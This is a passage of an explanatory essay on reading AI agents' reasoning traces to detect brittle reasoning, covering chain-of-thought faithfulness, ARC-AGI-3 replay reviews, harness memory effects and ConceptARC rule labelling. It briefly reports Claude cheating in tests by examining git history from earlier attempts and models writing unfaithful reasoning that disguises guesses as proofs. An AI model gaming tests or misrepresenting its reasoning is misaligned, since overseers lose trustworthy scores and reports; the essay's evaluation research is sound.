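# Reviewing AI Agents' Reasoning Traces to Detect Brittle Reasoning

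## What a reasoning trace shows that a correct answer does not

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text piece by piece, and an LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it run code, search a database, edit a file or issue a refund. The agent uses a tool, receives the result and generates more text, repeating these steps until it submits a final result. Developers mostly test agents with outcome-only evaluation, which scores each run of a task solely by whether the final result is correct.

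An agent can reach a correct result by a method that works only on the test inputs. Reading the record of the agent's steps is one proposed way to find such cases before the inputs change and the agent starts to fail.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-service desk whose written procedure requires an agent to confirm that an order is eligible before refunding it. Mohammadi then took correct runs and changed one step in each. In one version, the agent issues the refund without checking eligibility. If the order was eligible for a full refund anyway, the customer receives the right amount and the same reply as in the correct run. Mohammadi calls a fault "silent" if the required refund still happens, as it does here, and "loud" if it does not. A reviewer can detect this silent fault only from the list of actions, not from the request, the reply or the amount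 refunded. An agent that always skipped the check would produce correct results until a customer with an ineligible order requested a refund, because the simulated payment system (like many real ones, according to Mohammadi) pays out regardless. Mohammadi planted these faults by hand, so the example doesn't show how often real agents behave this way.

### What a trace contains

A reasoning trace is the written record of one run. An agent's trace contains its starting instructions, the reasoning text the model produced, each tool call, whatever the environment returned, and the final submission. The harness, the software that runs the agent on a test and passes it information, records all of this. The reasoning text that the model writes before an answer or an action is called the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, gives a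 short example in which the model is asked about the weather in Paris, writes some reasoning, calls a weather tool, gets back "20°C, sunny" and answers.

An agent's final message may not match what it did. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked". The outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. A good outcome-only test therefore checks the database and ignores the message, but it still doesn't examine the agent's reasoning.

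The parts of a trace also differ in what a reader can conclude from them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue against treating the chain of thought as showing how a model thinks, but they exempt tool calls and tool results, which have a meaning outside the model. If the record contains a refund of 80 dollars, then the agent refunded 80 dollars, whatever it wrote beforehand, but its written explanation may not be the reason it did so.

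Outside reviewers often cannot get the raw reasoning trace. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withhold it. Claude's visible reasoning is a summary that a second model writes. Anthropic omits even the summary by default on its current models, and no setting returns the original. OpenAI also withholds the original for the models it hosts, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to obtain the full text from gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. So an outside reviewer of one of the strongest models usually has a complete list of actions and, at best, a paraphrase of the reasoning, which could easily omit a small logical slip.

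### Why the score cannot settle it

Brittle reasoning gives correct results on familiar inputs but fails when the inputs change in ways that sound reasoning would handle. If a puzzle becomes so hard that no method could solve it in the time available, failing it is not a sign of brittleness. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives later, such as a new kind of customer or a reworded question. A perturbation is a deliberate, controlled change that researchers make to an input or a trace.

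Brittle reasoning often relies on a shortcut, a rule that gives correct results on the tested inputs by using a feature incidental to the task. If the right answers on a multiple-choice test happen to be the longest options, "pick the longest" is a shortcut. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, lists brittle multi-step inference, spurious rationales and poor performance outside the training distribution among the field's recurring failures.

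A score doesn't show whether a system reasoned soundly, as an invented example illustrates. Systems A and B each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. B reasons soundly on all 90, while A reasons soundly on 72 and uses a shortcut on the other 18. Suppose the inputs then change, so that sound reasoning still gives the right answer 95% of the time but the shortcut does so only 30% of the time, and each system still misses the ten questions it missed before. B would then be expected to answer about 86 questions correctly and A about 74.

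| Invented example | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct before the shift, by sound reasoning | 72 | 90 |
| Correct before the shift, by the shortcut | 18 | 0 |
| Score before the shift | 90 | 90 |
| Sound answers that survive (95%) | 68.4 | 85.5 |
| Shortcut answers that survive (30%) | 5.4 | 0 |
| Expected score after the shift | about 74 | about 86 |

More generally, if a share *s* of the 90 correct answers rests on the shortcut, the expected score after the shift is 90 × (0.95 × (1 − *s*) + 0.30 × *s*), or 85.5 − 58.5*s*. The score of 90 is compatible with any *s* from 0 to 1, so the expected score after the shift could be anywhere from 27 to about 86. Adding a thousand questions of the same kind would make the 90% estimate more precise but would not help determine *s*.

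Reading the traces might give an estimate of *s*, but the estimate could be wrong. A reviewer who spots only 9 of the 18 shortcut answers would predict about 80 for System A, where the true figure is 74. The 30% can't be found by reading traces, because measuring it requires changing the inputs. If the feature behind the shortcut is still present after the shift, the shortcut might work as well as sound reasoning does, and the two systems would stay level.

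### Correct, valid, faithful

Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. Cancelling the 3s in 13/39 gives 1/9, when the true value is 1/3. If a pupil writes down the cancelling, the written work accurately shows how the pupil got the answer, and a teacher who reads it can expect the same mistake on the next fraction. Suppose another pupil copies 1/4 from a neighbour and then writes out a proper division of both numbers by 16. This derivation is valid, but it misleads the teacher about how the pupil got the answer.

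People often confuse trace validity with faithfulness. A trace is valid if its written steps form a correct derivation of the answer, and faithful if they reflect what actually produced the answer. A reader can check validity by following the steps, but checking faithfulness usually requires an experiment, because an unfaithful trace may look fine.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports two kinds of failure. Models sometimes answered yes when asked whether X is bigger than Y, and yes again when asked separately whether Y is bigger than X, with a coherent-looking argument each time. A reviewer who read only one of the arguments would not see the problem. Models also used subtly illogical steps to make a guess at a hard mathematics problem look like a proof. A careful enough reader could catch those steps.

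Kambhampati and colleagues report that, in their own group's experiments, models often gave correct answers after incorrect steps, and correct steps did not guarantee a correct answer. The link between correct steps and correct answers was weakest on problems unlike the training data. This is a problem for trace review, since unfamiliar problems are where reviewers would want the trace to be informative.

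*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) scored seven models on 975 questions. One measure, coherence, was how rarely a classifier found a sentence of the reasoning contradicting the sentence before it. Across 28 pairings of a model with a question set, coherence had no significant correlation with correctness (r = −0.083). Microsoft's small Phi-2 was the least accurate of the seven models (0.426) and the most coherent (0.860). I would not give these results much weight, because the measure only captures how smoothly the text reads.

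The measure is a weak stand-in for validity because neighbouring sentences can agree with each other and still be wrong, and a one-sentence answer receives the maximum coherence score by convention. Most of the models were also small or well behind current ones.

A trace helps a reviewer find brittle reasoning when its text is invalid but faithful, as with the pupil who cancels the 6s. If the text is unfaithful, valid reasoning gives false reassurance, and invalid reasoning gives a false alarm because the process that actually produced the answer may be fine.

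### Other things a reader will find

Some odd behavior in a trace is cheating rather than brittle reasoning, meaning that the agent gets at the answer or the grader without doing the task. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of file changes) from previous attempts. Cheating resembles a shortcut in that it stops working once somebody removes the leak, but the remedy is to fix the test, and the cheating reveals little about how the model reasons without a leak.

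Rule-breaking is also different from brittle reasoning, since an agent can break a rule reliably. It is not always clear whether an agent has broken a rule. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in a customer-service benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, and Anthropic thought its solution was better for the customer than the expected one.

An agent's results can vary randomly from run to run on the same input. Evaluators measure this with pass^k, the estimated probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three of three attempts. Repeating the test does not expose a shortcut that fits the tested input, because the shortcut can succeed every time.

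Reading traces can also provide evidence that correct answers did not come from shortcuts. *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark in which agents answer questions from archives of workplace documents, includes a manual inspection of all 413 correct runs from its two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The inspectors found no runs that had read the answer directly or reached it without the intended reasoning. On one question that only GPT-5.5 solved, the agent wrote a program to parse the tables, dropped the incomplete years and computed the growth rate in code. The inspection is decent evidence against those two kinds of shortcut, but it does not by itself establish how the same agents would do on a different archive.

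Anthropic warns that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order are too rigid, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not think of, and it often prefers to grade what the agent produced. This is a reasonable objection to judging an agent's route at all, but the same guide also advises against taking scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. Reviewers can follow both pieces of advice by asking whether a route would work elsewhere, even if it was not the expected one. Reading traces takes time, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output or trace.

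### Right for the wrong reasons?

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* described the wider dispute behind this in July 2026. One critical paper it discusses, an Apple team's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Farajtabar, 2025), reports tests on puzzles whose complexity the researchers could raise step by step. Past a certain point, the models' accuracy collapsed completely. Their reasoning text also got shorter near that point, although they had room to write more.

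Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were wrong and attributed them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Bubeck said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. Later results strongly support him. AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

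The critics accept these results. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute began her summary of the field with "It works", but she doubts that the reasoning text is necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model, and notes that some of it can be removed without harm. Subbarao Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching, and that the intermediate text makes a good answer more likely without describing how the model reached it. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that the usual training rewards faithful text.

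So the two sides are partly talking about different things. A correct proof is correct however the model found it, and the model doesn't need to find it again. Mitchell herself draws a comparison with AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which is useful even though nobody knows exactly what associations it relies on. An agent that handles refunds, however, will meet thousands of new cases, most of which nobody will check. We want a system like that to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not we call that reasoning, as Tal Linzen of New York University and Google put it to Quanta Magazine.

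The evidence on each side also has gaps. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed conceded that failures in smaller, open models may not carry over to the newest products. Bubeck cited the published chain of thought for the unit distance proof, but OpenAI actually published a summary that two human experts had rewritten with another model's help.

Kambhampati and colleagues recommend verifying the solution instead of reading the reasoning text for reassurance. They cite a study from their group in which showing people the reasoning, or a summary of it, made them trust the answer more whether or not it was correct. Their advice is good for an answer already in hand, but verifying that answer does not show whether the agent will handle the next input correctly. Their argument also does not rule out tool calls as evidence, and in the refund example the tool calls exposed the fault.

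Any claim to have found brittle reasoning in a trace raises two questions. The first is what the trace showed that the score did not. The second is whether anyone changed the inputs and showed that the agent then failed, or only assumed that it would.

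## Game-playing agents that won a level on a wrong theory

An observer can answer both questions from a single run of a game with several levels. The second level changes the inputs, so if an agent won the first level on a mistaken idea of the rules, the observer can see whether that idea still works.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 such games, built by a nonprofit that makes AI benchmarks. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. To check that ordinary people could finish each game, the Foundation gave it to ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed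 every level without having seen the game before.

The first level is a tutorial, and the designers made it easy enough that random play sometimes wins it. In the game ls20, this happens about once in 355 attempts. Later levels require the player to combine what the earlier ones taught, and the Foundation checked that a million steps of random play did not win them. So winning the first level is weak evidence that an agent understands a game, and winning the second is much better evidence.

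The scoring partly accounts for this. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the agent needs 100, its efficiency is 0.1, which the Foundation squares to give 1% credit. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third, so an agent that wins only the first level gets at most 6.7%.

The Foundation based part of its case for building a new test on a reasoning trace. Its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used static puzzles in which numbers stand for colours. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on them, the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. The Foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in what the model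 had learned, which a high score could not have revealed. The trace is good evidence that the model knew the test, but it doesn't show how many of the model's answers depended on that knowledge.

### The review of 160 replays

By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. These scores don't show what went wrong, so the ARC Prize Foundation read the runs. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays that show each action alongside the model's reasoning.

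The team downloaded the logs of every run the two models had made on the 25 public games, out of 135 in total, and wrote a reference strategy for each game. It then used Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, to compare the reasoning in each run with that strategy and find where the reasoning went wrong. The team next looked for patterns across each model's games, and then across both models. Finally, a person checked the findings.

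The written strategies make this review much stronger than an ordinary reading of a trace. If a model writes that a click teleports its character, the reviewer can look up whether it does. Few people who review agents at work have a reference like that. But ARC Prize doesn't report how many of the AI reviewers' findings humans rejected when they checked them, and it calls one failure the most dominant pattern without giving counts.

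In two games, Opus 4.7 noticed what an action did but failed to work out what it was for. In cd82, a game about pouring paint, it knew by step 4 that one key rotated a container, and by step 6 it had seen another key pour or dip the paint. It never combined these into a plan to rotate the container and then dip it to copy the target picture in the corner. In cn04, it had found the right interaction, rotating a shape and then placing it, by step 23. But by step 60 it was trying to make whole shapes overlap and tracking a progress indicator that did not exist.

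The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about key combinations, for Breakout. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's trace, where it wrote that the game "could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top". The Decoder thinks this assumption left the model no chance of progress. The quoted sentence is only a guess, though, and doesn't by itself show that the model played as if the game were Breakout.

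GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning under the default tests, so ARC Prize collected its traces in a separate "analysis mode", meant to draw out more explicit descriptions of how the model interprets a game and what it will try next. GPT-5.5's official score does not come from those runs, and Opus 4.7's traces come from the standard set-up. ARC Prize interprets the traces as showing that Opus settled on a wrong theory and acted on it aggressively, whereas GPT-5.5 came up with many ideas, some of them right, and committed to none. But a set-up that encourages a model to describe its interpretations may well produce more of them. The contrast could be real, but ARC Prize can't separate it from the difference in set-up using these traces.

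### A lucky win and a lost insight

In ARC Prize's remaining failure mode, a model wins a level but learns the wrong lesson from it, or no lesson. This is the failure mode closest to brittle reasoning, and its clearest example is a run of Opus 4.7 on the game ka59.

The first level of ka59 has two characters and two targets. Opus understood this layout but wrongly believed that a click teleported the active character. Acting on that theory was still enough to clear the level, which Opus did in 37 actions. ARC Prize does not say what a click does, but it describes the second character as switchable, so the click probably switched control between the two. That could easily look like teleporting to a player who expects only one active character.

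The second level required the real mechanic, which involves matching shapes and pushing. Opus did not re-examine why it had won the first level. Its teleport theory turned into "click each target to fill it", and the run never recovered. Static puzzles, such as those in the related ConceptARC set, have no second level to expose a rule that worked by luck.

A reader who knew the rules of ka59 could have seen from the trace up to action 37 that the win was a coincidence. Knowing only that Opus had cleared the level would not have been enough. The second level changed the input, and Opus failed on it.

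Opus's run on another game, ar25, makes this harder to generalise. Opus worked out by step 4 that movement in ar25 is mirrored, and it cleared the first level with this correct theory. The second level adds an axis that the player can move, which Opus discovered at step 227. It then drifted from this finding and began to write about punching holes and needing a flip, neither of which is part of the game.

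| Opus 4.7 run | Theory on level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Score for the game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ka59 | False (a click teleports the character) | Won in 37 actions | Failed | 2.04% |
| ar25 | True (movement is mirrored) | Won | Failed, after finding the new mechanic | 0.15% |

The run with the false theory scored more than ten times as high as the run with the true one. The score depends on how few actions the agent takes, so an agent that wins quickly by luck scores higher than one that understands the game but takes more actions. Someone reading the traces would have ranked the run with the true theory higher.

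But the reader's ranking would not have predicted much either. A reviewer who approved of Opus's theory after the first level of ar25 would have expected Opus to cope with the second, and it didn't. Average scores were below 1%, so a reviewer who predicted failure for every run would nearly always have been right without reading any traces. To show that traces predict failure, someone would have to collect the first-level wins, mark each theory true or false without knowing what happened next, and compare how the two groups did on the second level. ARC Prize read the runs after they had failed and picked out two that illustrate its point. The 160 replays come to about three per model per game, and ARC Prize doesn't report whether Opus made the same mistake in its other attempts at ka59.

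### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) proposed another explanation for failures like these. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than the ones ARC Prize had reviewed, had scored 7.8% on the benchmark. The score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed.

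Following ARC Prize's example, OpenAI examined some of the runs and at first saw much the same thing. The model spent a long time on each action, made little progress and did not seem very intelligent. OpenAI then found two features of the harness that explained much of the confusion.

GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before each visible reply. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every action. On the next turn the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which meant that on a long level the model lost its early moves too. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 frames fit within that limit.

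OpenAI's own products instead keep the private reasoning in the conversation, and when the conversation grows too long, they replace the older part with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI rebuilt the ARC-AGI-3 harness with both settings on and ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games again. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens (the chunks of text a model generates). OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

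According to OpenAI, keeping the reasoning made the model think less before each action and follow more coherent strategies, and compaction helped it retain what it had learned in longer runs. OpenAI gives a score only for the two settings combined, so we can't tell how much each contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol with the new settings solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

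ARC Prize used a bare harness so that official scores would measure the model and not the ingenuity of whoever built the software around it. Before the launch, researchers it had hired built harnesses around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried these on the rest. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that a specially engineered harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

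That objection doesn't apply to OpenAI's settings, which contain nothing about the games and were already in use in ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use.

### Blaming the model for a harness fault

OpenAI's experiment undermines using the spring scores to measure how well these models learn. It also undermines part of the replay review, because several of the failures ARC Prize described are what one would expect from a player with no memory of its own thinking. Such a player would see what a key does but not build on it, or find the right idea and later drift away from it.

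The replays did not show this problem. A viewer can go back to step 4 at any time and so is baffled when the model forgets what it wrote there, but the model may no longer have had access to that step. A trace that records what a model wrote and did, but not what the harness showed it at each turn, makes a loss of memory look like poor reasoning. Flawed test tasks in customer service can mislead a reviewer in a similar way. ARC Prize's replays can also omit some of the model's reasoning. The software's documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, explains that the harness trims long reasoning before uploading it but keeps the full text in local files.

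It is less certain whether the same fault held back Opus 4.7. ARC Prize scored both models with the same standard harness, so Opus presumably lost its private reasoning too. But OpenAI tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, and no one has published a rerun of Opus 4.7 that changes only its memory.

Memory loss could explain the ar25 run better than the ka59 run. In ar25, Opus understood the mirrored movement at step 4 and went astray after step 227. If the harness had the same limit in May, the early frames and replies had dropped out of view long before then, and Opus could remember its insight only if it had kept restating it in its notes. The harness is a very plausible cause of that failure. In ka59, Opus won the first level within 37 actions, most or all of which might have fitted within the limit, and its theory was already false by then. Forgetting does not explain why Opus misread a click in the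 first place.

Losing its private reasoning between turns could still explain why Opus's misreading lasted. If Opus privately considered teleporting as one possibility among several but mentioned only teleporting in its visible reply, then on the next turn it would have seen teleporting stated as fact, without the doubts. This is speculation, but a rerun with the reasoning retained could test it.

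Claude models can do far better on these games with different software around them. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Neither result isolates the effect of memory, because both systems changed much more than memory. But the results make it hard to argue that Claude models cannot form a working theory of an unfamiliar game.

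The ka59 case still shows that an agent, meaning a model together with its harness, won a level on a false theory and failed the next one. A company that had deployed that exact combination would have had a brittle agent, whether the model or the harness caused the failure. The cause matters when the company decides how to fix it, because switching on two settings is much cheaper than training or buying a better model. Reading the runs led OpenAI to suspect the harness, but OpenAI needed an experiment to confirm it.

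### Newer models and newer replays

ARC Prize has since changed its testing policy to report results from two harnesses separately. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's memory features, such as retained reasoning and compaction.

The low scores from the spring are out of date for the leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table below compares adapter scores with Standard scores. The Standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except for GPT-6 Astra's. Claude's 97.72% appears to be an adapter score, since ARC Prize's figures for the OpenAI and Google models match their adapter scores.

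| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (September, maximum effort) | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

If that is right, the bare harness also reduces the performance of current Claude models, but only by about half as much as it does for OpenAI's. This is the best available evidence of how the harness affected Opus 4.7, but it is weak because Fable 5.2 is a much stronger model and may write better notes.

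ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a replay analysis published on 3 September 2026, describes the reverse of the May failures. Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The replays can't show whether the model would have lost without the rules, because an agent that wins almost everything leaves few failures to compare against.

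Some developers have built the missing check into the agent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes Retrodict, an agent that must show that a proposed rule accounts for everything recorded so far before it takes another action. Retrodict scored 99.9% on the public games. OpenClaw, which ARC Prize had adapted in May with memory and the ability to run code, scored 5.2%, so memory and tools are not always enough. The leaderboard does not hold the underlying model constant, so the check may not explain the whole gap. In ka59, the check would have caught the teleport theory only if one of the 37 actions had contradicted it. If every click on the first level fit the theory, the agent would have discovered the error only by deliberately trying something new, such as clicking on an empty cell.

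Smaller models still fail these games. In October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%, about what GPT-5.5 scored in the spring. Their runs would suit a blind comparison of true and false first-level theories, preferably with the models' memory left on.

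## Puzzle solvers that reached correct grids by unintended rules

In the older, static ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. If a mistaken rule happens to produce the right grid, the solver gets full marks and the rule isn't tested further.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised October 2026), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, asked solvers for the rule as well as the grid. They borrow a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is how well someone does on a test, and competence, which is the general ability the test is designed to measure. A solver can do well on the test without having that ability, or have it and still do poorly.

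The puzzles came from ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell presented in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). They built it around 16 simple ideas, such as "above and below" or "inside and outside", and meant the puzzles to be easy for people. Each idea has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 test grids.

Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025 and now well behind the leading models. The models received the grids either as images or as text tables of digits from 0 to 9, with each digit standing for a colour. The main results come from runs at medium reasoning effort in which the models could write and run Python code.

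The human answers came from the 2023 study. Participants saw pictures, had three attempts at each item, and explained their rule only if they succeeded. Beger and colleagues counted only first attempts.

### Three labels for a rule

A rule is "correct-intended" if it fits the demonstrations and uses the idea the designers had in mind, "correct-unintended" if it fits the demonstrations but relies on something else, and "incorrect" if it does not fit them. Any of the three can come with a right or a wrong grid.

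In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions, which the team labelled correct-intended. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code, and remove the first two. This rule fits every demonstration, so the team labelled it correct-unintended, even though it gave the wrong test grid. o3's rule was to delete all the smallest objects, which did not fit the demonstrations.

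One team member labelled each rule, a second reviewed the label, and the whole team discussed doubtful cases until they agreed. As a check, four people independently labelled 192 rules. Pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.70. This agreement is respectable, but low enough that I would ignore differences of a few points between models.

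| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Text | Text | Text | Pictures |
| Right grid on first attempt | 75.6% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 73% |
| Of the right grids: intended rule | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Of the right grids: unintended rule | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| Of the right grids: incorrect rule | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 4.1% |
| Of the right grids: no usable rule | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 18.8% |

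o3 scored slightly higher than people, but about 27% of its right grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, against about 7% for people. Its score alone would not have revealed this. Extra thinking didn't help much either. Without Python, moving o3 from low to medium effort raised its accuracy from 68.3% to 77.1%, while the share of right grids with an unintended rule went from 19.2% to 22.4%.

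The human figure is less certain than it looks, because nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to label. If none of those people had the intended idea, the figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's, though I doubt that extreme assumption is close to the truth. People also saw pictures, so they had no digits to find patterns in, and nobody has tested them on the digit version.

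### The middle colour

In another puzzle, the input is a line of colours and the answer is a single cell in the middle colour. o3 gave this rule. Claude's rule was instead to list the values that appear least often, sort them in ascending order, and return the second smallest (or the only one, if there was just one). This rule fits all the demonstrations and gave the right answer on the test grid. Gemini's very similar rule also gave the right answer.

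Claude's rule can fail when the stripes are reordered. Suppose the input is three stripes with the codes 2, 4 and 7, which are red, yellow and orange. Each colour appears once, so all three tie for rarest, and the second smallest code is 4. The middle stripe is also 4, so both rules answer yellow. Swapping the first two stripes puts red in the middle, but Claude's rule still answers yellow. It answers yellow for all six orders of these stripes and is right for two of them.

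A reviewer can't tell the two rules apart from the output grid alone, but can work out from Claude's stated rule which input would break it. However, Beger and colleagues did not run this example, and Claude might not repeat the rule if they did. When they ran each model three times on 48 items, the label on the model's rule stayed the same in all three runs only 54% to 56% of the time, although the overall share of each label hardly changed. A stated rule is therefore better evidence about one answer than about how the model will approach the same puzzle in another run.

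### Unintended rules that would still work

Beger and colleagues stress that a rule can be unintended without being false. More than one rule always fits a small set of demonstrations, and a model that receives digits has some reason to look for patterns in them. Whether a rule is brittle depends on the inputs it is later applied to.

Some of the unintended rules would clearly fail on other grids. In an "above and below" puzzle, o3 relied on the out-of-place colour having a higher code than the main colour, which happened to be true in both demonstrations. Recolouring the picture would make that rule fail. Claude found the bottom shape in a stack by looking for the colour that filled the least of its bounding box. This rule would also have passed the designers' extra tests for that puzzle, but it fails when a sparse shape lies on top.

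Gemini's rule for an "inside and outside" puzzle turned a magenta cell black if the cell touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The team labelled this rule unintended because it uses connections between neighbouring cells instead of containment. But being connected to the edge is a good definition of "outside", and the rule would still work with different colours or a larger grid. The share of unintended rules therefore overstates the share of brittle ones, though nobody has measured by how much.

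Unintended rules were also more common for some kinds of puzzle than others. On average, about 30% of the text rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, but the share was 71% for puzzles about which shape lies on top in a 3D stack. Few of the models' rules for those puzzles mentioned depth.

### Whether the models used the rules they stated

The models gave the rule as part of the answer, separately from their hidden chain of thought. A model could therefore find the grid in one way and describe another, and written explanations are not always faithful. The team checked by hand whether each stated rule accounted for its grid, whether or not the grid was correct. In the text version, the rule accounted for the grid in 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's, excluding answers with an unclear rule or an unusable grid.

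This check is weak when the grid is right. For the stripes 2, 4, 7, the answer 4 matches both rules, so the match doesn't show which one the model used. Wrong grids are more informative. If a model states an odd rule and submits the exact wrong grid that rule produces, it very probably used the rule. o3 gave about 61 wrong grids alongside unintended rules. Since fewer than 2% of its answers failed the check, most of those grids probably followed the stated rule.

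### Evidence that the rules fail on new inputs

The solver has to find a rule from the demonstrations alone, so the test grid is itself a new input. Together, the study's accuracy figures and label counts show how often each kind of rule led to the right grid.

| Text version | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right grid when the rule was intended | 96% | 95% | 77% |
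| Right grid when the rule was unintended | 55% | 54% | 36% |

Both kinds of rule fit the demonstrations, but the unintended ones failed far more often on the next grid. This is better evidence than a pair of hand-picked runs because it covers every rule the team could label. It still isn't a blind prediction, since it is unclear from the study whether the labellers knew if the grid was right. Harder puzzles may also produce both unintended rules and careless mistakes, which would widen the gap even if the rules were harmless.

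The team also ran a small experiment that replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", which leaves every puzzle the same but removes any pattern in the numbers. On the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 averaged 79% over two runs with digits and 65% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, its score fell from 23% to 15%.

This change should not affect sound reasoning, so the drop is a sign of brittleness. Beger and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the digit format through training on ARC puzzles. Even so, GPT-5.2 was not necessarily using rules like Claude's, since it might just have read the unfamiliar format less accurately. It would help to collect its rules for both versions and check whether the puzzles it failed only after the change were the ones it had solved with rules that used the digits.

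### Right rules and wrong grids

The models' scores fell sharply when the puzzles were presented as pictures. o3 produced the right grid for 29.2% of items, Claude for 6.9% and Gemini for 5.8%. A reader who saw only these scores would conclude that the models had hardly understood the puzzles.

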